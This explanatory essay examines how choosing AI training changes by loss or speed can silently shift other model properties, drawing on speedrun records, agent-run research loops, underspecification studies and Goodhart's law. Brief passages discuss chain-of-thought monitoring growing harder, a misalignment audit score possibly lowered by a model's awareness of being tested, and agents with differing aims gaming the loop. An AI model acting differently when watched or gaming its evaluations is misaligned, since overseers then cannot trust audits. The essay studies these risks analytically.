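# Unmeasured side effects of choosing AI training changes by loss or speed

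## How changes to training are chosen, and what loss measures

Language models are neural networks trained to predict text. Developers show the network a very large body of writing and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. They make many choices along the way, such as which writing to use, how to arrange the network's parts (the architecture) and what rule to follow when adjusting the weights (the optimizer). Researchers call the full set of choices a training recipe, and they revise it constantly. They usually judge a revision by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, or by the time or computation that training takes to reach a given loss.

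A model has many properties besides its loss and speed. These include how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right, how well it handles unusual inputs, how much of its training text it memorizes, and whether its safety training survives later changes. When a developer keeps a change only for its loss or speed, any shift in these other properties is a side effect, which may be harmful, harmless or welcome. How common and how large such shifts are is an open question. Loss predicts a good deal about a model, so it isn't obvious that models with the same loss can differ much in other ways.

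For years most developers used an optimizer called AdamW. In 2024 contributors to a public speed contest replaced it with a new one, Muon, for most of a small model's weights, because the model then reached the same loss sooner. The Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are thousands of times larger, later used Muon too. Records in the contest were awarded for speed, so nobody had to test whether a model trained with Muon is as well calibrated as one trained with AdamW to the same loss, or whether it memorizes the same passages.

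### Loss and its units

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that a program called a tokenizer cuts out. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. If that probability was 1, the penalty is 0. If it was 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. The average penalty over a text of N tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

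L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on. The loss is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, works through the same calculation and notes that the result is also called log-perplexity.

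Suppose a model has read "The old" and the text goes on "dog ran off", with one token for each word.

| Correct next token | Model's probability | Penalty in nats | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |
| ran | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2 |
| off | 0.125 | 2.079 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.386 | 2 |

The loss is 1.386 nats per token. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 4, so the model's uncertainty was on average equal to that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Bits per byte is the total penalty in bits divided by the length of the raw text in bytes. The three words with their leading spaces are 12 bytes long and their penalties total 6 bits, so the result is 0.5 bits per byte.

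A second model that gave each of the three words a probability of 0.25 would also score 1.386 nats. The first model gave "dog" a higher probability and "off" a lower one, but the average loss is the same. Over billions of tokens, a great many different sets of probabilities can produce the same average.

Developers judge a model by its validation loss, which is its loss on text they kept out of training, because a model can lower its loss on training text by memorizing it. Validation loss still depends on the tokenizer. If a tokenizer cuts text into longer pieces, the model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. Measuring loss in bits per byte removes most of that problem, which is why Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a company's account of its own recipe, reports results in that unit. Magic also extracted the text of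 its test documents with different software from what it used for its training data, because a model can learn the software's quirks and look better than it is.

No unit removes the dependence on which text one tests. Magic's figures allow a small matched-loss comparison, meaning a comparison of models that have equal loss but different recipes. One of its training runs ties with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much more expensive Chinese model, on private code. On other held-out text the two come apart, in both directions:

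| Held-out text, bits per byte (lower is better) | Magic's run | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| Computer science papers | 0.425 | 0.437 |
| Physics papers | 0.431 | 0.422 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.367 | 0.354 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 0.647 | 0.678 |

The recipes differ in nearly everything, so the figures don't show which choice caused the gaps. The most likely cause is the mix of training data. Still, someone who looked only at the first row would have concluded that the models were equal.

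Loss can also mislead when the training data changes, because a model has lower loss on text that resembles its training data, so a test set can favour one corpus over another. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han (2026) tried to measure how much recent progress came from better data and how much from better models. They trained small models on combinations of each year's public recipe and public corpus, from 2019 to 2025. They explain that they could not use loss on a fixed text to compare models trained on different corpora, so they used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, although it was noisier. At their largest scale, better data, the kind of change for which loss is least reliable, had cut the computation needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and better models had cut it 3.7-fold.

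### Where loss sits in training, and what an optimizer does

The first stage of training, called pretraining, is next-token prediction on a huge corpus. It produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Safety tuning uses both methods to teach a model, for instance, to refuse dangerous requests. Raschka says, roughly, that pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later stages let it access that knowledge. Pretraining loss therefore measures the model before the later stages change it.

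In every stage of training, an optimizer uses the model's errors to change its weights. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a slight increase in each weight. The simplest optimizer moves each weight in the direction opposite to its gradient, by a small amount that depends on the learning rate.

AdamW adjusts the step size separately for each weight. It keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A weight with small but steady gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients. AdamW also applies weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.9999 per step, in addition to the gradient update.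 The "W" indicates that this shrinkage is separate from the gradient scaling.

Muon updates whole matrices of weights. It averages recent gradients into a matrix of proposed changes, which usually acts strongly along a few directions and weakly along the rest. It then makes those strengths nearly equal through a few rounds of matrix multiplication, known as Newton–Schulz iteration, so directions that ordinary gradients would barely change get a full-sized update. Developers normally use Muon for the matrices inside the network and AdamW for the rest, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

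Two optimizers that treat weak directions so differently need not end at the same weights, even when they end at the same loss. Researchers use the term underspecification for the general case, in which many different models score equally well on the measure used for selection.

### The loop, and the nanoGPT speedrun

To test a proposed change to the current training recipe, developers train a model with it, nearly always a small one because a full-sized run can cost millions of dollars. They compare the model's loss after a fixed training budget, or the time it took to reach a fixed loss, with the figure for the unchanged recipe. They keep the change if the result is better and discard it if the result is worse. The next proposal starts from the updated recipe, so any side effects of an accepted change remain unless someone later removes them.

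The nanoGPT speedrun is a public example of this loop. Keller Jordan started it as a contest to train a small GPT-2-type model, with 124 million parameters in the starting version, on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The target is a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 27, which is equivalent to choosing among 27 equally likely tokens. The code that reaches the target fastest holds the record, and anyone can read it and build on it.

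Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. Because the gains multiply, the total can be split into factors for each type of change. By one estimate, trivial changes such as a library upgrade, together with adaptations that took some expertise, account for about 21-fold, and deep ideas and breakthroughs, including Muon, for only about 1.5-fold. Switching to a newly released attention library alone gave 30 percent. When the changes are grouped by origin, techniques imported unchanged from elsewhere gave 6.7-fold, reworked techniques 3.0-fold and new inventions 1.6-fold, though inventions became more frequent as the easy imports ran out.

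Records are judged only by the time taken to reach a loss of 3.28. Most probably needed no other measure, because faster code for the same arithmetic should leave the trained model more or less unchanged. Other records changed what the model computes. Record 18, for example, lowered a setting called the logit softcap from 30 to 15. The softcap squeezes the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, which limits how lopsided those probabilities can become. Changing it can therefore affect the model's confidence fairly directly, but the contributor had to show only that training reached the target loss sooner.

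It is also uncertain whether a result from a model this small carries over to a large one. Magic says its recipe combines tens of changes to architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, whose effects multiply. Its staff found that many things that help tiny models do not help big ones, and that they could remove some features most language models have without harm at large scale. Patel and Han add that efficiency at small scale may understate the value of architecture work, much of which went into keeping very large runs from breaking down.

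### When AI agents run the loop

Choosing training changes is easy to automate when the choice depends on a single score that is quick to compute. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026), a small public code base, is close to the simplest example. An AI agent edits a training script, trains a model for five minutes, and keeps or discards the edit based only on whether the validation loss, measured in bits per byte, fell. Speed also affects this loss, because faster code trains on more text in five minutes.

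Agents have also shared credit with people for four of the speedrun's records. One of these agents, Station, noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting called window_size. Contributors had missed this for months. An ignored setting adds no time to a run, so they had no reason to look based on the score.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger trial, from May 2026, in which the company had OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work on another track of the contest for two weeks. The rules fixed the model, its architecture and the data, but the agents could change the optimizer, the starting weights, the schedules and settings such as weight decay. They did about 10,000 runs. Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry, and Codex reached it in 2,950. Contestants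 had to show that a result was larger than the random variation between runs, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement.

On this track the score was the number of steps, with no limit on clock time, so an optimizer that made every step slower could still win. The score did not measure training speed, calibration, memorization or later trainability.

According to Prime Intellect's notes, the agents tended to add components and rarely tried removing any. When the company had them remove one component at a time from Claude's final recipe and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, because some of the components had been doing harm. If a loop can accumulate components that hurt the metric it selects on, there is little reason to expect it to keep out components that hurt metrics it doesn't measure. The agents also dropped promising methods before tuning their learning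 rates. One of these was an optimizer called SOAP, which they dropped in the first round but which was part of both of the best recipes in the last round.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, gave agents separate specialities, such as architecture, data or schedules, and a shared log of everything that anyone had tried. People chose none of the 1,197 trials once the search was under way. The three tasks had different scores:

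| Task | What the evaluator scored | Limits on a valid result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf (text) | Validation bits per byte | 16 MB file, 10 minutes on eight processors | 1.0810 to 1.0722, down 0.81% |
| NanoChat-D12 (text) | CORE, a composite of benchmark tasks | Fixed training budget | 0.1618 to 0.2244, up 38.7% |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 (images) | Training time | At least 96% accuracy | 26.36 to 25.15 seconds, down 4.59% |

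The percentages don't share a scale, so the 38.7 figure isn't evidence that the agents were better at one task than another. In one series of trials for that task, an agent found that a slow attention routine was wasting time, and later proposals used the time saved to train on more text.

Across the three tasks, the agents kept 45 changes, fewer than 4 percent of those they tried. A control experiment on Parameter Golf, in which Ning and colleagues withheld the shared log, shows how much each kept change depends on earlier ones. In 200 trials, the agents with the log improved the score by 0.73 percent and those without it by 0.33 percent. The agents could not edit the evaluator, so they could not simply print a better score. The accuracy floor in the image task is a gate, a second test that a change must pass regardless of its effect on the main score. None of the tasks had a gate for calibration,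 robustness or memorization.

### Why developers trust loss

Loss is a meaningful measure for choosing training changes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large corpus (Pachocki, 2026). Compression and prediction are the same task here. If a model gives the next token a probability p, a compression program can use the model to store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so the three words in the example above would compress to 6 bits. To predict the next line of a proof or a program well, a model has to learn something about proofs and programs.

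Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, measured on a held-out sample of the company's code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are nats per token, as Raschka reads them, perplexity fell from 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the model at 0.76. An average over mostly easy tokens can hide a large change on the few hard ones, which may be why the drop looks small compared with the gain in mathematical ability.

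METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published pretraining loss figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The change could mean that OpenAI suddenly got better at finding training recipes. A commenter in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used idle computing power. The curve alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this.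 Mowshowitz also sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on the chart, although the two are almost three years apart and most of what users noticed in that time came from training done after pretraining.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. He objects to Pachocki's further proposal that companies pause at agreed levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. A Chinese-language report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures behind his objection, which compare each base model's loss with the finished model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a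 scale that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Each company measures loss on its own text in its own units, so loss can only be compared between models from the same company. GPT-4o and o3 are level on loss but 22 points apart on capability, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum.

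This evidence about side effects is weaker than it looks, because the models with equal loss went through different later training, which probably caused most of the difference between them. The table does show that pretraining loss doesn't determine the finished model. But to assess a change like the switch to Muon, one would need to know whether two base models with equal loss and different recipes would differ after identical later training, which the table doesn't show.

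机器之心 also reports that, in Kaplan's view, several choices could make pretraining loss look worse without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning: a different decay of the learning rate near the end of the run, an extra training objective, or test data in an unfamiliar format. He is worried about companies gaming a limit, but the loose link between loss and the final model's strength also matters when developers choose changes honestly. If some changes affect the loss without making the final model stronger or weaker, then a process that keeps whatever lowers loss will sometimes keep a change that doesn't improve the model, along with any side effects it has.

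A more systematic check, on models whose weights anyone can download, suggests that loss is a fairly good measure of capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the capability index of each of 19 reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from its release date and its base model's loss. Together these explained 90 percent of the variation. At a fixed loss, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate at which the best open models improved overall. Measuring loss on web text, code or a miscellaneous mix made little difference, although single datasets agreed less well with one another. This supports the view that loss is largely one underlying quantity. The 90 percent figure is limited evidence for loss, because it comes from only 19 models and release date explains part of the variation. The index is also an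 average of task scores, so predicting it well doesn't show that loss tracks calibration or memorization.

There is some evidence on properties other than capability. 机器之心 reports scores from an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, for four Claude models that went through later training as one batch. The score fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan treats this as preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may partly explain its low score.

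Oversight may become harder as loss falls. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before an answer. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any working, and it has reported that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra became somewhat harder to read. Kaplan accepts the concern but replies that the models that do the monitoring also get stronger. If lower loss is the cause, every change that is chosen for lowering loss and succeeds makes the problem slightly worse, whatever the recipe, and comparing two recipes at equal loss would not reveal it.

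## Why selecting on loss can move other properties

Two recipes can produce different models at the same loss only if training is underspecified, meaning that the loss doesn't fully determine the model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its usual definition, in which many different models do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Developers get one of those models and can't tell which from its score on that data.

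One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is an epidemic forecast that uses no neural network. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate equal to the transmission rate minus 1/D, where D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the growth rate so far is 0.2. A transmission rate of 0.3 with D = 10 fits as well as a rate of 0.4 with D = 5, because 0.3 − 0.1 and 0.4 − 0.2 both equal 0.2. But with D = 10, about 30 percent of the population is infectious at the peak, compared with about 15 percent with D = 5. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the fitting program's starting value for D.

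When training is underspecified, models trained in the same way have different faults. In a more familiar problem, the training data give every model the same fault. For example, doctors often draw ink around skin lesions they think are cancerous, and one diagnostic model came to rely heavily on the ink. Training that model again would probably produce the same fault.

### Models that tie on the usual test

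D'Amour and colleagues used that difference to detect underspecification. They trained a model many times, changing only something arbitrary between runs, usually the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. They checked that the copies scored about equally on ordinary held-out data, then measured how much their results varied on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't cover.

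In one case they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had already been trained on 300 million images. They stress-tested the models on artificially damaged ImageNet photos and on ObjectNet, a set of photos of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
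|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones, but only about three times as much when the brightness changed. The bigger model's scores varied less than the smaller model's on pixelated photos but more when the contrast changed, so scale didn't consistently reduce the variation. A copy's score on ordinary photos did not reliably predict its score on the damaged ones.

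D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times, which gave 100 models for each task. On one task, rating how similar two sentences are, the models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then compared how similar each model rated "a doctor is walking" to a sentence about a man and to one about a woman, and did the same for other professions. The gap between the two ratings correlated with the real share of women in each profession at 0.7 in some models and 0.3 in others. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 96.0 to 96.5 percent, while the corresponding correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

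On the pronoun task, models that shared a pretraining run tended to resemble one another. The five base models were trained with the same recipe, and fine-tuning didn't erase the differences between them. This is relevant to whether base models with equal loss would still differ after identical later training, which Kaplan's figures don't show.

A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) reported a more extreme case in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On questions that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent,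 while guessing would have scored 50. A model can do well on the standard test by answering yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first, and some of the models relied on this shortcut far more than others.

Most of what McCoy and colleagues measured was stable, though. Any two of their models agreed on 93.1 percent of the standard examples, on average, and results were reasonably consistent in five of the stress test's six main categories. Results differed widely in the sixth, which contains examples where every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, but not as one unbroken run, and where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

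The difference between the copies also shows in their weights. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that used grammar and the copies that used the shortcut lie in separate basins, which are regions of possible weights where the loss is low throughout. A straight line from one basin to the other passes through weights with a higher loss.

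Retraining with new seeds finds only some of the models that fit the data equally well. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (*Predicting is not Understanding*, 2022) looked for more by training several models together with a penalty for relying on the same features. For questions about photographs, they obtained three models that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but used different parts of the image. They define the degree of underspecification as the share of an architecture's possible models that fit both the training and validation data but disagree with one another on other data. They conclude that performance on familiar data can't identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data without further assumptions.

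All of these models are small by current standards, and most learned a narrow task from a labelled dataset. Pretraining on a large part of the written internet leaves fewer kinds of text unfamiliar, so it may leave less of a model's behaviour undetermined. The experiments show that properties can change while the score stays the same. But they varied arbitrary choices such as seeds, and there is no reason to expect a seed to push a property in one direction rather than the other. Whether choosing changes by loss would do so depends on how those changes lower the loss.

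### Shared causes, trade-offs and chance

The same cause can lower a model's loss and change another of its properties. Suppose a developer repeats a set of encyclopedia articles five times in the training data. The repetition helps the model learn the facts in them, which lowers its loss on other text about the same subjects, but it also makes the model more likely to reproduce the articles word for word. The side effect can also be helpful. A model that learns grammar better will have a lower loss and will probably cope better with sentences with unusual structure.

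In a trade-off, lowering the loss uses up something another property needs, such as part of the model's fixed number of weights or fixed training budget. If a developer puts more code into the training data, less of both is left for everything else, perhaps including Icelandic. When the validation text contains plenty of code and almost no Icelandic, the loss falls while the model's Icelandic gets worse.

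The property can also move by chance. A new architecture or optimizer leads training to a different solution, much as a new random seed does, and that solution happens to be a little more or less robust. When the developer keeps the change because it lowers the loss, the difference in robustness is kept too, a pattern biologists call hitchhiking.

It is usually impossible to tell from a single accepted change whether a property moved because of a shared cause, a trade-off or an accident. Over many changes, shared causes and trade-offs tend to push a property the same way each time, while accidents push it both ways and partly cancel. Comparing models at the same loss can identify only some shared causes. It can detect the effect of repeating the articles, because another recipe could reach the same loss without the repetition. It can't detect a change in a property that simply follows the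 loss, because the two models will match on that property too.

### The correlated response

Animal and plant breeders have long dealt with selection that changes traits they didn't select for. To predict the change in a single selected trait, they use the breeder's equation, R = h²S. R is the change in the trait's average in the next generation. h² is the heritability, the share of the variation that passes to offspring, and S is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and that of the whole population. If the plants chosen as parents average 10 centimetres taller than the population and the heritability is 0.4, their offspring should average about 4 centimetres taller than that population.

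Russell Lande extended this to several traits in 1979. In 1983 he and Stevan Arnold showed how to estimate the strength of selection on each trait in wild populations, in what Svensson (2023), in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations*, calls a landmark paper. The equation is:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Δz̄ is a list of the changes in the average of each trait from one generation to the next. G is a square table of genetic variances and covariances. Its diagonal gives how much each trait varies genetically, and the other entries give how strongly each pair of traits varies together. β is a list of selection gradients, one for each trait, and each gives how much fitness rises when that trait increases and the others stay the same. For two traits, the equation becomes:

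Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

If selection ignores trait 2, then β₂ is zero but trait 2 still changes, by G₁₂β₁. That is the correlated response.

In the lecture notes *Selection on multiple characters*, Holsinger (2001) applies the equation to Arnold's data on garter snakes in California. Inland snakes have 16.21 more body vertebrae and 9.69 more tail vertebrae than coastal ones. The genetic variances are 35.46 for the body and 37.30 for the tail, with a covariance of 11.35. Selection gradients of 0.414 for the body and 0.134 for the tail would produce the difference. Selection on the body alone would therefore add 11.35 × 0.414 = 4.7 vertebrae to the tail, nearly half of the tail's total change. The calculation assumes that selection caused the whole difference, although isolated populations also diverge by chance.

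A correlated response can even outweigh direct selection. After a storm on Lake Michigan, researchers collected 94 bugs, of which 39 were alive. Other things equal, a larger thorax improved a bug's chances of survival (standardized gradient 0.58). Yet the survivors' thoraces were slightly smaller on average, because selection against large wings was stronger (−0.74) and wing and thorax size were correlated (0.71). Similarly, a developer who gave calibration some weight alongside loss could still end up with worse calibration.

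The equation can be applied to training by treating the candidate changes in one round as the population, and their effects on loss and on some other property as the traits. Biologists have to estimate β, and Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out that selection on an unmeasured trait can mislead them, because the equation covers only measured traits. A developer who selects on loss alone, however, already knows that β is zero for every other property, but doesn't know G. Estimating G would require measuring the other property for many candidates, including rejected ones, and a selection process that measures only loss never collects that data.

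Inheritance is also simpler than in animal breeding, because an accepted change passes whole into the next training recipe. A gain from a lucky random seed doesn't pass on, as long as the next round trains from a new seed, just as an animal's offspring don't inherit the extra size it gained from a good summer.

### Fifty rounds of selection

In a hypothetical example, a developer tries 20 changes in each round and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. The changes' effects on some other property, such as accuracy on a test the developer doesn't run, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. How much a change lowers the loss is only weakly correlated with its effect on that property, with a correlation of 0.2.

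The selection intensity, i, is how far the winner lies above the average candidate, in standard deviations. For the best of 20 draws from a normal distribution it averages about 1.87. The gradient on loss is then i/σ_L, where σ_L is the standard deviation of the gains in loss. The covariance is r × σ_L × σ_P, where r is the correlation and σ_P the standard deviation of the effects on the property. When one multiplies the two, σ_L cancels:

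expected shift per round = i × r × σ_P = 1.87 × 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.37 points

Over 50 rounds, the expected shift is about 19 points. With no correlation, the expected shift is zero, but the property still changes randomly by about 1 point each round, which gives a spread of √50, or about 7 points, after 50 rounds.

| Correlation with the gain in loss | Expected shift, one round | Expected shift, 50 rounds | Random spread, 50 rounds | Chance of ending below the start |
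|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 5 | 7 | about 1 in 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 19 | 7 | less than 1 in 200 |

A negative correlation gives shifts of the same size in the opposite direction. The expected shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the random spread grows only with the square root of that number. At a correlation of 0.2, the expected shift exceeds the spread after about 7 rounds; at 0.05, it takes about 115. Someone who checked the property after three rounds would probably see only noise.

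Because σ_L cancels, how far the property moves does not depend on the size of the gain in loss. A late round that improves the loss by a thousandth can move the property as far as an early round that improved it by a tenth, as long as the changes in the late round are just as disruptive.

That condition often fails, and so do the example's other assumptions. Many accepted changes barely affect the model. Most speedrun records, for example, probably made the same arithmetic run faster. If only 10 of the 50 rounds involved changes that could move the property, the expected shift would be about 4 points and the spread about 3. Measured loss also depends partly on luck. If random seeds caused half of the variation in loss between candidates, the correlation would fall from 0.2 to 0.14 and the expected shift from 19 points to 13. Real loops don't take exactly the best of every 20 changes, though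 the agents of Ning and colleagues were about as selective, keeping fewer than 4 percent of the changes they tried.

The example also assumes that the correlation stays at 0.2 and that effects add up. Holsinger gives a similar warning about G, which biologists usually treat as constant over many generations. In training, the most important exception is a property that the loss penalizes. If a model becomes so overconfident that its predictions get worse, changes that correct the overconfidence will start to be selected, and the property will stop drifting. This correction doesn't happen for a property that hardly affects validation loss. The 0.2 is also made up, and with a correlation near zero the directed shift disappears.

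### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimizing a measured proxy can break its relationship with the goal. In training, loss is the proxy and a good model is the goal. A side effect is a Goodhart problem if it damages part of the goal that the loss doesn't measure.

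Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant and the hardest to avoid. Manheim and Garrabrant write the measure as the goal plus random noise. Choosing the highest measured value selects for both the goal and the noise, so the winner is usually worse than it looks. If the goal and the noise have equal variance, about half of the winner's apparent advantage is noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

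In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Jordan, who later founded the nanoGPT speedrun, found that differences in test accuracy between training seeds were almost entirely noise. He trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds and divided the test images into two halves. The quarter of the models that did best on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points, so a developer who tried many seeds and kept the best would have gained almost nothing. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether this kind of selection on noise belongs under Goodhart's law at all, because including it makes the definition very broad.

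In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the system to a region where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds they were built for. For small models with a high loss, nearly everything may improve as the loss falls, because such a model does nearly everything badly. This may not hold at the losses today's largest models reach, and a change tested on a tiny model may have different side effects in a big one.

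Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Scores on two school tests may be correlated because both reflect general ability, but if a teacher drills one skill that helps on both, each score becomes a worse predictor of the other. Similarly, training on text that closely resembles the validation set lowers the loss without improving the model as much elsewhere. The most extreme intervention is to change the score directly.

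Adversarial Goodhart needs another party with its own goals, which the ordinary loop doesn't have. Such a party could appear if AI agents run the loop and have aims that differ from the developer's, or if governments tie rules to loss and companies try to get around them.

The harm from over-optimizing a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. They prove that which case occurs depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, meaning how often very large gaps occur, and that long tails favour the strong case. Suppose one candidate in 100 damages the model but lowers the measured loss enormously through a flaw in the test. A round of 20 candidates has an 18 percent chance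 of including one like this, and the developer would select it. Over 50 rounds, if such candidates kept appearing at the same rate, the developer would accept about nine of them.

### Does the optimizer decide which solution training finds?

In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues argue that researchers judge optimizers too narrowly, by speed alone. Speed would be enough if the loss were convex, shaped like a single bowl, because every good optimizer would then reach the same lowest point. But a neural network's loss has many low points. Different optimizers take different paths early in training and can end at different low points, so the optimizer helps determine which of the architecture's possible solutions training finds.

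The main example from Pascanu and colleagues is forgetting. Basic gradient descent and AdamW both treat each weight separately. If several weights could each correct an error, both methods adjust all of them, overshoot, and have to correct again. The optimizer Shampoo can avoid some of this because it estimates how changing one weight alters the gradient for others. Pascanu and colleagues expected training with Shampoo to store each task in a smaller part of the network, so that later tasks would overwrite less of it.

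One test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A small network learned three versions of the task in turn, each with the pixels scrambled differently. All three optimizers started from the same weights and were tuned separately, and training on each task stopped at the lowest test error. Averaged over ten seeds, the network trained with Shampoo did best across the three tasks because it forgot less, and its internal representation used fewer dimensions. In a second test, a network learned the digits two at a time, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. With Adam, AdamW's predecessor, it was accurate only on the last pair by the end. With Shampoo it also forgot, but it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and lowering Adam's learning rate didn't close the gap.

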